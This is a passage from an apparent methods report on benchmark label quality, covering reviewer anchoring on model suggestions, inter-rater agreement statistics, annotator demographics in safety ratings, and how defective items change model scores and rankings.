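The models' scores give a better idea of how many questions had a fault that mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of text-only questions. Most of the other models' scores imply the same share.

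| Rule for counting a question as faulty | Questions covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree with the answer | Similar to the next row | 18% |
| Published research contradicts the answer | Chemistry and biology | About 30% |
| Auditors changed the question or answer | Text-only | About 26% |
| Auditors didn't pass it unchanged | All 2,500 | 73% |

The corrections raised the scores of the seven models in the main comparison by 8 to 12 points on the full text-only set. Their ranking stayed the same, except that one tie broke.

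All seven models also scored higher on the repaired questions than on the full set. GPT-5.2, for example, answered 52% of the repaired questions correctly, compared with 43% overall. The makers' filter may explain this, since keeping only questions that models failed would also keep easy ones with wrong labels. But the experts also had models' suggestions available when they decided on the repairs. If the suggestions swayed them, the new labels would be closer to the answers models tend to give, which would also raise the models' scores.

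### Seeing the model's answer first

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, tested how strongly it affects people who review a model's labels. They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 paid online annotators.

The main part used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each excerpt. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Each annotator worked under one of four arrangements:

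- In the control group, annotators saw only the excerpt.
- In the second group, they also saw a list of "suggested tags", which GPT-4 had chosen.
- In the third group, they saw the same list with a note that it came from AI.
- In the fourth group, GPT-4's choices were already highlighted on the form.

In the control group, which saw no suggestions, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. In the groups that saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were presented. If the control group's majority was correct, 60% of GPT-4's labels were wrong, but the groups that saw them first rejected only 13% to 19%. As reviewers, those groups would have caught at most about a third of the wrong labels.

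Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to calculate each model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Its largest gain on any one label was from 0.20 to 0.76. In a repeat of the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. In both cases, the model's answers stayed the same, and its scores rose because the human labels had changed.

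The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the conversations. In the control group's labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination, with 4 excerpts, but it had 19 when the list included GPT-4's suggestions.

The annotators who were given suggestions had little reason to notice the problem. They felt more confident and did about as well as the control group on questions that tested basic understanding. They took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 in the control group, but part of that time was spent on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

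These labels were matters of interpretation, so the experiment can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. Some suggestions may have reminded people of a label they had overlooked. The annotators were also not specialists, and an engineer checking a calculation may be harder to sway. But the experiment shows that a reviewer's approval of a visible label isn't an independent judgment. The reviewers of CSEBenchmark avoided this problem by answering each question themselves before anyone compared their answer with the label.

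Wang (2026) also kept human and automated judgments apart in *MIRROR*, which tests whether models know the limits of their own abilities. Models generated the benchmark's 5,000 basic questions and checked the answers. For a human audit, Wang labelled 420 items from six of the benchmark's experiments without seeing the automated labels. Wang then compared the two sets of labels in a separate pass and worked out why they differed, so the comparison couldn't change the original human labels.

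In the first pass, Wang agreed with the automated labels on 89.8% of the items. In the second pass, Wang attributed 40 of the disagreements to software that had misread a model's response, one to an ambiguous item and one to a truly wrong label. The reported "genuine error rate" of 0.24% counts only the truly wrong label, although misread responses can also make a score misleading. The misread responses were concentrated in one experiment, on spotting false premises, where they affected 35 of 220 items.

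The second pass gives weaker evidence than the first, because Wang could then see the automated labels and had a stake in the benchmark. Someone else could have settled the disagreements. But Wang reports both results, so readers can see how much the low error rate depends on the second pass.

### Agreement and accuracy

Builders often cite reviewer agreement as evidence that a review was reliable. The two raters in *BenchBench* agreed on whether an item had a fatal flaw for 97.3% of 146 items. But their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.32. PubHealthBench's experts similarly had 81% agreement but a kappa of 0.39.

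The *BenchBench* figures imply that both raters flagged one item, only one rater flagged another four, and both passed the remaining 141. Because flags were so rare, chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement. The raters' actual agreement was 1.3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 4, which gives the alpha of 0.32. Alpha is also unstable with so few flags. If both raters had flagged two of those five items instead of one, alpha would have been 0.56.

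Chance-corrected agreement can be much higher even when raw agreement is lower. Wang also had five people label 600 MIRROR items without seeing the automated labels. Pairs of them agreed on 90% to 96% of the items, less than in *BenchBench*, but their kappas ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 because chance would have produced only about 56% agreement.

A high kappa doesn't show that reviewers are right. Suppose 16 of 160 items are defective, and two reviewers working independently each catch half of the defects and raise no false alarms. On average, both catch 4 defects, each catches another 4 alone, and both miss the last 4. They agree on 152 of the 160 items, or 95%, even though each has missed half of the defects. If they instead catch the same 8, perhaps because they share a misconception, they agree on every item and their kappa is 1, but they still miss half of the defects.

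When reviewers work independently, the overlap between their findings can show how much they miss. In the first case, each reviewer caught 4 of the 8 defects that the other found. That suggests a sensitivity of 50% and a total of 16 defects, which is correct. In the second case, both reviewers found the same defects, which would wrongly suggest that they had found all of them.

If each *BenchBench* rater flagged three items, with one in common, the same calculation gives an estimate of nine flawed items, compared with the five flagged by at least one rater. An estimate based on one shared item is unreliable, and the calculation assumes that every flag was right.

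Showing reviewers the same suggestion can also raise their agreement. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the form already highlighted those labels. Agreement between models isn't independent confirmation either. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against the control group.

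Low agreement isn't always a sign of error, since careful reviewers may label an item differently because of their values or culture.

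## How annotators' backgrounds affect labels

A reviewer's background affects whether they notice a defect in an item with a checkable answer, and it can affect which label counts as correct when an item asks for a judgement. If 30% of annotators (the people who assign labels) think that 27 is prime, they are wrong, but no calculation can settle who is right if 30% think that a chatbot's joke about a religion is harmful. Reviewer sensitivity and specificity make sense only for checkable items, because they compare a reviewer's verdict with a truth that doesn't depend on the reviewer.

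### What a background includes

Several different things go under the name of background, and they act on labels in different ways:

| Part of a background | Item with a checkable answer | Item that asks for a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A chemist spots a second correct option that a layperson misses | A safety specialist applies a written policy, while a layperson relies on their own sense of harm |
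| Language and local knowledge | An Icelandic speaker notices that the country Turkey has become a bird | A local reader recognizes a caste insult that an outsider takes for a neutral phrase |
| Demographic group | Usually little effect | A reply may seem more threatening to the group it concerns |
| Values | Usually little effect | Two people understand a reply in the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable |
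| Being an author of the benchmark | The author fills in missing information from memory, so the question seems complete | The author knows which label the item was meant to have |

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how far specialists and laypeople can differ. The researchers collected 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 annotators in the United States, each of whom rated all 350, and dropped 19 for careless work. The company's safety specialists labelled the same conversations.

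The specialists' label differed from the other annotators' majority label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% the reverse was true. The specialists may be better at spotting harm. But they also write the guidelines for this kind of work, so their labels may be closer to the company's policy. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

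### A panel from one group

Suppose 60% of the people in group A and 30% of those in group B would call a certain chatbot reply unsafe. The builders show the reply to three annotators and use the majority's answer as the label. The label is "unsafe" if all three say so or if exactly two do. If p is the share of the group that would call the reply unsafe, then

> probability of an "unsafe" label = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

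For a panel from A, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. For a panel from B, it is 0.027 + 0.189, or 21.6%. A panel from A is three times as likely to label the reply unsafe as one from B, although neither panel has made a mistake.

Suppose the benchmark has many replies that divide the two groups this way, and the builders recruit a new panel for each reply, always from the same group. The table shows the share of replies that would get the label "unsafe", with 95% margins in percentage points.

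| Replies labelled | Panels from A | Panels from B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.8% ± 9.4 | 21.6% ± 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 64.8% ± 3.0 | 21.6% ± 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 64.8% ± 0.9 | 21.6% ± 0.8 |

Labelling more replies makes each result more precise but doesn't bring the two results closer together. If half the chatbot's users are from A and half from B, 45% of them would call each reply unsafe, and the majority would call it safe. Panels from A would label most of the replies unsafe, however many they read. Using the same three people throughout would add a further error from their personal strictness, which labelling more replies wouldn't remove either.

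Larger panels drawn from a single group widen the gap, because they reproduce that group's majority view more reliably. Five-member panels would say "unsafe" 68.3% of the time in one group and 16.3% in the other. Drawing three people at random from all users removes the tilt towards one group. Such panels would still say "unsafe" 42.5% of the time, because three people often include an "unsafe" majority even when only 45% of users hold that view.

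### Studies of safety ratings

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a real reply that divided annotators about as sharply. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, including 36% of the 25 White annotators (95% interval 20% to 55%) and 70% of the 23 Black annotators (49% to 84%). The intervals are wide because the groups are small. At those rates, the majority of a three-person panel would label the reply unsafe 30% of the time if the annotators were White and 78% of the time if they were Black. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't typical.

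Homan and colleagues' full analysis covers 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators in the United States and India. Race alone had no clear effect on the ratings, but some combinations of race and gender did. They estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to find a problem. The estimate for East Asian women comes from a group of only 24 people, some of them men. They also report a strong effect of age, but its direction is unclear. They write in the text that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in a figure caption that "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

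Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable annotators partly by finding those who disagreed with the others unusually often, which could have hidden some differences. They inspected these people's answers by hand before removing anyone, which was sensible because someone with an uncommon but sincere view also disagrees often.

Annotators' values can affect labels more directly than their group membership. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues had 641 people rate 15 social media posts, and 173 people rate about 600 more. According to Homan and colleagues, annotators' identities and beliefs were more closely related to their ratings of anti-Black posts than to their ratings of vulgar posts or posts in African American English. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa add in *Who and What?* (2026) that more conservative annotators in that study rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than others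 did, and posts in African American English as more toxic. Because these annotators were more lenient about one kind of post and stricter about another, adjusting for each person's overall strictness would not remove the difference.

Similar findings exist for images. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, cite the 2023 NLPositionality study by Santy and colleagues as evidence that people's social position affects what they find offensive. For their own study, they recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. Each person rated about 50 images for how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them. Participants consistently expected more harm to others than they reported for themselves, and the size of the difference varied between demographic groups. A benchmark's labels will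 therefore depend on which of the two questions its builder asks.

### Demographics predict individuals poorly

Other studies find that demographic attributes explain little about how a particular person labels. This is compatible with the panel example, because a difference between groups can be too small to predict individual votes well but still change a majority label. Group A's rate in that example is twice group B's, but if the two groups are equally large, group membership explains only 9% of the variance in individual votes. Guessing each person's vote from their group would be right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "safe".

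Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested such predictions directly. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, the last of these taken from DICES. They then trained a language model to predict each person's rating in four versions:

- from the text alone;
- from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education;
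- from the text and an identification number for the person;
- from all of these together.

When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, demographic attributes improved its predictions somewhat. Each person's identification number improved them much more, and including the attributes as well made no substantial difference. For people the model had never seen, the attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the attributes' gain for people it had seen came mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes, which had in effect served as an identification number.

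Maurer and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They analysed two full datasets of offensiveness and hate speech ratings, using a statistical model that gives each annotator and each text its own baseline. No demographic attribute or attitude had a clear effect by itself in either dataset. An earlier study of the offensiveness data had found demographic differences, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the individual baselines may explain why their result differs. Each annotator in that dataset rated about 50 comments, so without individual baselines, one unusually strict person counts as 50 separate pieces of evidence about their group. Similarly, 20 questions from one bad template can look like 20 independent defects.

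Their method pulls small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't show that demographic effects are absent. They also found that background mattered for some texts. The older the annotators were, the more their offensiveness ratings depended on whether a comment contained hateful words. Averaging over all items can hide an effect like this. If two groups differ by 30 percentage points on 10 items and agree on the other 90, their average difference is only 3 points, yet those 10 items may matter most in a safety test.

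The wider literature is also divided. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites studies that found demographic differences, but also a 2023 analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, concludes that the effects depend on the task and are less consistent when the subject isn't socially sensitive. It also warns against inferring one person's labels from their group. Nor can a benchmark builder learn what women and men in general think by recruiting one of each.

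### Disagreement caused by the instructions

Annotators may also disagree because they understand the task differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement about safety. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's message when the instructions ask about the chatbot's reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't say whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Or annotators may understand both the task and the policy but hold different values. The respective remedies are better training, a clearer policy and a decision about whose values to represent, none of which a majority vote provides.

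To tell these causes apart, Oesterling and colleagues train a simple model of each annotator to predict labels from the concepts a text mentions, such as ammunition. The models were over 80% accurate when the annotators were language models. For the human annotators in DICES, the models reportedly revealed both unclear instructions and differences in priorities between demographic groups. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the two can be hard to separate, since making a vague rule precise often means choosing between values.

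The wording of the instructions for *IndicSafe*, a safety test in 12 South Asian languages, could lead annotators with the same values to choose different labels, even if they followed the instructions carefully. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had annotators sort chatbot responses into "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" and "ambiguous". The definition of "safe" includes a clear and appropriate refusal, but a clear refusal also fits the definition of "refusal". The instructions also tell annotators to choose "ambiguous" if they are unsure, but "unsafe" if a response feels "60/40 unsafe".

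DICES has clearer rules, but they define "unsafe" broadly. Annotators answered 16 questions about each reply, and the reply counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". The questions cover both immediate physical danger and whether the chatbot promoted a brand, which few people would call a safety problem.

Benchmark builders can test whether an unclear instruction is causing disagreement by rewriting it and having similar annotators label the same items again. Any disagreement that disappears probably came from the wording, while the rest is more likely to reflect annotators' values, though some may still come from carelessness.

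### One teacher and eighteen bilingual annotators

A review by one person can be informative if that person has the right expertise. For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions and answers for American school science standards, and kept 2,228 after automated checks. A co-author who had taught science in grades 7 to 12 for ten years reviewed 240 of them. She had not helped generate the items or seen them before.

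The teacher found no wrong answers and four questions that didn't fit their standard (1.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.6% to 4.2%). One of the four asks what an ecosystem service is. The stored answer is correct, and an ecologist would probably have passed it. The teacher rejected it because the question asks only for a definition, while the standard is about how resource management, human populations and biodiversity affect one another. Her teaching experience mattered because she was checking fit as well as correctness.

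Whether a question fits a standard is partly a judgement. The teacher who reviewed the questions rejected one because its standard calls for mathematical representations and the question has none. But she also noted that questions for standards involving mathematics often described relationships in words instead of formulas. A stricter teacher might have rejected more of these, but we can't estimate how many from one reviewer.

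The sample may not have been random either. It contained no questions for about 30 of the standards, all numbered 5 or higher within their topic. A random draw would be unlikely to produce this pattern unless the full benchmark also has few questions on those standards.

IndicSafe involved many more people. Its researchers wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into each of the 12 languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators, all employees of the organization that ran the study, labelled 3,000 of the 60,000 chatbot responses. They checked the automated grader's labels, so their work provides little evidence about whether the prompts were sound.

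Eighteen annotators covered 12 languages, an average of one and a half per language, or somewhat more if some people covered several. They share an employer, and so few people may not represent the range of views among a language's speakers. Their instructions also suggested using Google Translate if needed, which could hide nuances that a bilingual annotator would otherwise catch.

The annotators' agreement with the automated grader, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The grader may be worse at Nepali, or the annotators for Nepali may have been stricter or more lenient than those for Hindi. With so few annotators per language, it is hard to tell which.

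In a separate check of 720 of the 6,000 translated prompts, reviewers replaced 28 (4%). Checking translations depends mainly on language skill, so one fluent reader can do much of it well. Judging whether a response about caste or religion is harmful requires several readers in each language, preferably not all from the same workplace.

### How backgrounds reach items that nobody reviewed

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes a shift from people writing labels to people checking a model's output. When people check only a sample of that output, their backgrounds still influence the items they don't read, through a few early decisions.

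Background first matters in the choice of human examples. If none of the experts who wrote the seed scenarios for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* thought of a danger that is common in another country, the generator had no example of it to follow. Similarly, if the original IndicSafe team overlooked a harm when writing the English prompts, that harm is missing in all 12 languages.

In 2019, Geva, Goldberg and Berant asked whether models trained on human-written datasets learn the task or the annotator. *Beyond Consensus* cites their work as evidence that individual annotators have stable biases, which enter the training data and affect how well models perform. A generator that works from a few people's examples may likewise copy their habits.

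Generation instructions also affect many questions at once. The former teacher found no diagrams or data-interpretation tasks in her 240 science questions. The builders had asked for questions and answers in text, divided into recall, conceptual understanding and applied reasoning, so the other 1,988 questions probably lack them too. Someone who had taught the standards might have asked for data tables at the start.

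A filter threshold can apply a panel's opinions to thousands of items that no panelist has read. Suppose a model gives every chatbot reply a harm score, and the builders set the cut-off so that the model flags the same share of replies as their human panels did. If 10,000 unread replies resemble those in the panel example, the cut-off labels about 6,480 of them unsafe when the panels come from group A and about 2,160 when they come from group B.

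The filter model may also favour some groups' views over others'. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) describes research in which most language models' judgements matched those of White participants better than those of Asian or Black participants. If a filter drops every item whose label differs from its own, it may remove more of the items whose labels reflect the views of the groups it matches less well.

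Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a defect, and that decision changes the estimate. The best estimate for the 1,988 unread science questions is zero defects if only wrong answers count, but the teacher's results suggest about 33 if a poor fit with the standard also counts. Builders who turn the definition into an automated check apply one person's idea of a good question to the whole benchmark.

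### How often papers describe their annotators

Readers can rarely trace these influences, because most benchmark papers say little about the people involved. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined the papers behind 30 widely used benchmarks for question answering and reading comprehension. Of the 29 that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information about them, even counting education and expertise as demographic information. None gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity.

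Many of these benchmarks have questions with checkable answers. For these, annotators' age or ethnicity may not matter much, but their expertise and education matter more. Only five papers reported the annotators' area of expertise, and only three reported their education. Half of the 30 papers gave no criteria for choosing annotators. In three, the annotators were people who were available, such as co-authors or colleagues. One paper described its authors as expert annotators, and another said that an "in-house expert" had filtered the data, without explaining what made the person an expert.

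Kraft and colleagues also found skewed content. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contain "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". The places mentioned in the benchmarks are mostly in North America and Western Europe. Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the annotators' backgrounds caused the skew, because the papers disclosed too little about the annotators. Some of it may come from Wikipedia, which many of the benchmarks use as a source.

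*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a standard field for recording annotator demographics and uses DICES as an example.

### Alternatives to a single label

For an item with a checkable answer, a single correct label is usually the right goal, and disagreement between annotators is a reason to look for a mistake. For an item that calls for judgement, builders can keep the majority label, give each group of annotators its own label, or record the distribution of votes. The table compares the work each method needs for 350 conversations at two minutes per rating, the median time in DICES. The numbers of annotators for the second and third methods are illustrative.

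| Method | Annotators per conversation | Total time | Result for a reply that 60% of A and 30% of B call unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 3 | 35 hours | "Safe" or "unsafe", depending partly on who is on the panel |
| Separate group labels | 25 from each of two groups | 583 hours | Usually "unsafe" for A and "safe" for B |
| Distribution of votes | 100 from all users | 1,167 hours | About 45% "unsafe" |

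A majority label is easy to score against, but it doesn't show how large the minority was. If the labels matched the majority of users, a chatbot whose every reply offends 45% of users would get the same perfect safety score as one whose every reply offends 5%.

Separate group labels show who objects, and builders can report a model's score for each group. The cost grows with every group they add. Even with 25 people from group A, the majority vote would be "unsafe" only about 85% of the time. DICES set out to balance 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, which left an average of about eight people in each, too few for a reliable label on a single conversation. Small groups also create a privacy problem, so Homan and colleagues merged some categories to keep people anonymous. Someone must also decide which groups to separate, and what to do when one group finds a reply acceptable and another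 finds it harmful.

A distribution keeps all the votes without requiring builders to choose groups, but it shows who objects only if they also record annotators' backgrounds. With 100 annotators, the margin of error for one reply is about ten percentage points either way. Builders who need only the average over the whole benchmark need far fewer votes per reply, as long as the votes come from many different people. A distribution also includes mistakes, so 45% "unsafe" doesn't necessarily mean that 45% of people object. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of opinion from careless ratings and badly designed questions.

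All three methods need people to read the item. For items that nobody reads, benchmark builders could instead ask a language model to answer as a member of each group would. Those answers may be unreliable, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic attributes barely helped even a trained model predict a new person's ratings.

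## What unreviewed errors do to scores and rankings

After repairs, the invented benchmark still has about 72 defective items among its 1,600 machine-generated ones. A model can get credit on a defective item if its answer matches a wrong label. The effect on a score depends on how many items are defective and how often the model gets credit on them.

### The score as a weighted sum

A benchmark's score is a weighted sum over its sources, which here are people and the generator:

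> score = sum over sources of w × [(1 − d) × a + d × g]

For each source,

- w is the share of the benchmark's items that come from it;
- d is its defect rate;
- a is the model's accuracy on its sound items;
- g is the share of its defective items on which the model gets credit.

The human-written items, which make up 20% of the benchmark, have no known defects left, and 4.5% of the machine-generated items are defective. Suppose a model answers 80% of the human-written items and 90% of the sound machine-generated ones correctly, and gets credit on 40% of the defective ones. Its score is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × (0.955 × 90 + 0.045 × 40), or 86.2%. It would score 88% if every item were sound, so the defects lower its score by 1.8 points.

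For two models that take the same test, w and d are the same, so subtracting one score from the other gives

> observed gap = sum over sources of w × [(1 − d) × (difference in a) + d × (difference in g)]

The first term in the brackets is the real difference in ability, slightly reduced. The second is the difference that the defects create. If both models get credit on defective items equally often, the second term is zero, so within one source the gap shrinks a little but the better model stays ahead.

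Defective items cancel a model's lead only if the trailing model gets credit on them much more often than the leading model does. The table shows how large that difference must be to cancel a lead of one percentage point on sound items.

| Defect rate | Extra credit on defective items that cancels the lead |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 points |
| 5% | 19 points |
| 10% | 9 points |
| 20% | 4 points |

### The highest score a model can expect

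A model that knows every answer still loses points on defective items. Its expected score, or ceiling, is (1 − d) + d × g, where d is the share of items that are defective and g is the share of those it is expected to get right according to the answer key. In most of PubHealthBench's invalid questions, a second option was as good as the labelled one, so Harris and colleagues assumed that a perfect model would pick the labelled option on about half of the invalid questions. With 5.5% of questions invalid, the ceiling is 94.5% plus half of 5.5%, or about 97%. The 24 models they tested averaged 60% on the invalid questions, and using that figure for g would put the ceiling just under 98%.

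Models can exceed this ceiling because it is only an expected score. GPT-4.1 got credit on 79% of the invalid questions, and a model that matched that rate while answering every valid question correctly would score 98.8%. A model that reproduced all the generator's mistakes could score 100%. The estimate also assumes that the reviewers found most of the defects, which FrontierMath's early reviewers didn't.

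The ceiling helps interpret high scores. GPT-4.5 scored 92.5% on the full benchmark, about five points below the ceiling, so most of its failures were probably due to its own mistakes rather than faulty items.

Harris and colleagues also compared 21 models' scores on the full benchmark and on the 760 reviewed questions. The rank correlation was 0.98, and the scores differed by less than a point on average. Chance alone would produce a difference of about one point with 760 questions. These results are good evidence that the reviewed questions are typical, and they justified testing the most expensive models on those questions alone. But they aren't evidence that the labels are right, because the reviewed set still includes its invalid questions. Two random samples from a benchmark with 30% wrong labels would match about as well.

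Scoring the reviewed set with and without its invalid questions is more informative. Excluding the invalid questions raised the models' scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

### Defects that affect all models alike

Random errors tend to cancel in a comparison because each is as likely to help one model as another. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test with prompts tailored to particular countries, reports 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped some of its automated judge's verdicts, at observed disagreement rates or, in some simulations, higher ones. The average rank correlation with the original order stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't rule out systematic bias, since real errors may consistently help the same model.

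Real errors can also change scores a lot while leaving the ranking mostly intact. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines 103 image-recognition models on pictures that models tend to get wrong. Accepting additional correct answers raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct. In one sample, about one in twenty pairs of models switched order after the correction. Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, on a scale from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair in the same order).

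The 8-point gain comes from a lenient rule that adds correct answers but still accepts the original label. A stricter rule, applied to a somewhat different set of images, also removed credit for naming objects that weren't in the picture. Under that rule, the same model gained only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The rule changed 26% of the model's errors to correct and 13% of its correct answers to errors, and because the model had more correct answers than errors, the changes nearly cancelled out. A correction that only adds acceptable answers can never lower a score, so it may overstate how much the defects had lowered the score.

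### Defects that favour some models

Researchers noticed before chatbots became common that some models benefit from wrong labels more than others. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied ten widely used test sets, including ImageNet's 50,000 validation images of everyday objects. A program flagged 5,440 ImageNet labels as suspicious, and paid workers rejected 2,916 of them. For 1,428 of these images, most workers agreed on the same replacement label.

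Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it drastically changed their ranking on the 1,428 relabelled images. The large model NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes.

The relabelled images made up 2.9% of the images with a settled label, too few to affect the overall ranking. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 only if that share rose to about 9%, and Northcutt and colleagues would have had to drop about 70% of the correctly labelled images to reach it. The way they found the errors may also explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 model proposed each replacement label, which gave an advantage to models that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second.

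PubHealthBench contains a small change of rank of the same kind. The percentages that Harris and colleagues report for its reviewed questions imply these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Valid questions (718) | Invalid questions (42) | All 760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 668 | 33 | 701 |
| o1 | 670 | 28 | 698 |

GPT-4.1 leads by three questions overall, but only because it got credit on five more of the invalid ones. On the valid questions, o1 leads by two. Neither lead is large enough to show which model is better, so it is safest to treat them as tied. The generator, Llama-3.3-70B, got credit on 62% of the invalid questions, about the same as the average model, so there is no sign that it benefited from its own mistakes, though 42 questions are too few to rule out a moderate self-bias.

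Correcting labels can favour a whole type of system. Word sense disambiguation means deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) scores one fixed set of answers against the original labels and then against two successively corrected versions, so any change in a score comes from the labels. Large language models gained substantially from each correction. Systems trained specifically for the task gained only a fraction of a point from the second, because most of their remaining errors were on items it did not correct. The original labels had therefore understated how well the language models performed relative to the specialized systems.

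Unreviewed errors can have a large effect on rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that rankings of systems that turn questions into database queries were only weakly correlated before and after the errors were corrected, on the same items. Land and Bikel found that some models' answers match wrong labels unusually often, possibly because the same wrong labels were in the models' training data.

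Removing any items can change a ranking by chance, so a study of defects needs a comparison with random removal. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions and is unrelated to BenchMaker, makes this comparison. Removing questions with predicted writing errors from 12 benchmarks moved some of the ten models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random did. Removing questions with shortcuts to the answer, or questions that models may have seen in training, didn't change the order of the models.

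### High scores and the GSM8K revision

Defective items account for a larger share of failures in stronger models. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are defective and every model gets credit on half of them. A model that answers 80% of the sound items correctly fails 21.5% of the benchmark, and only about one in nine of its failures is on a defective item. A model that answers 99% of the sound items correctly fails 3.45%, and nearly three quarters of its failures are on defective items. Score differences between models at that level can easily come from the defects.

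GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, had reached this stage by early 2025, when leading models scored about 95%. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised parts of GSM8K and 14 other benchmarks. They examined every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They removed 26 bad questions from a set of 300 in GSM8K and corrected one label. The average number of failures per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so defects had caused about half of the failures. Defects had caused 77% of failures in SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, and 5% in MMLU's high school maths questions, where the team found only two bad questions.

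The other failures were real model errors, which people would have missed if they had dismissed the last few per cent as label noise. In one problem, a school needed exactly 737 buses for a trip. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided correctly, then rounded 737 up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after GSM8K was revised. The revision had marked 88 of the 997 questions they used as invalid. They describe this as about 5%, but it is 8.8%, close to the 9% in the sample of 300.

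Neither the paper nor a summary from the Stanford AI Lab gives the scores behind the two ranks. Removing 88 of 997 questions can raise a model's score by at most 8.8 points. For that to lift DeepSeek-R1 from near the bottom to second place, almost every other model must have scored no more than about nine points below DeepSeek-R1's revised score. That is possible among strong models but hard to believe of a large group that includes weak ones, unless the revision also changed how a program graded the answers.

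DeepSeek-R1's high place after the revision is credible. In tests by Vendrow and colleagues, it failed only one of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions, tying for the fewest failures among 24 models. Grading faults may explain much of its low place before the revision. Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, and 28 of those had grading faults. For example, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A fault like this penalizes a model on many questions for how it writes its answers, whatever its ability in maths.

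### Errors by the judge

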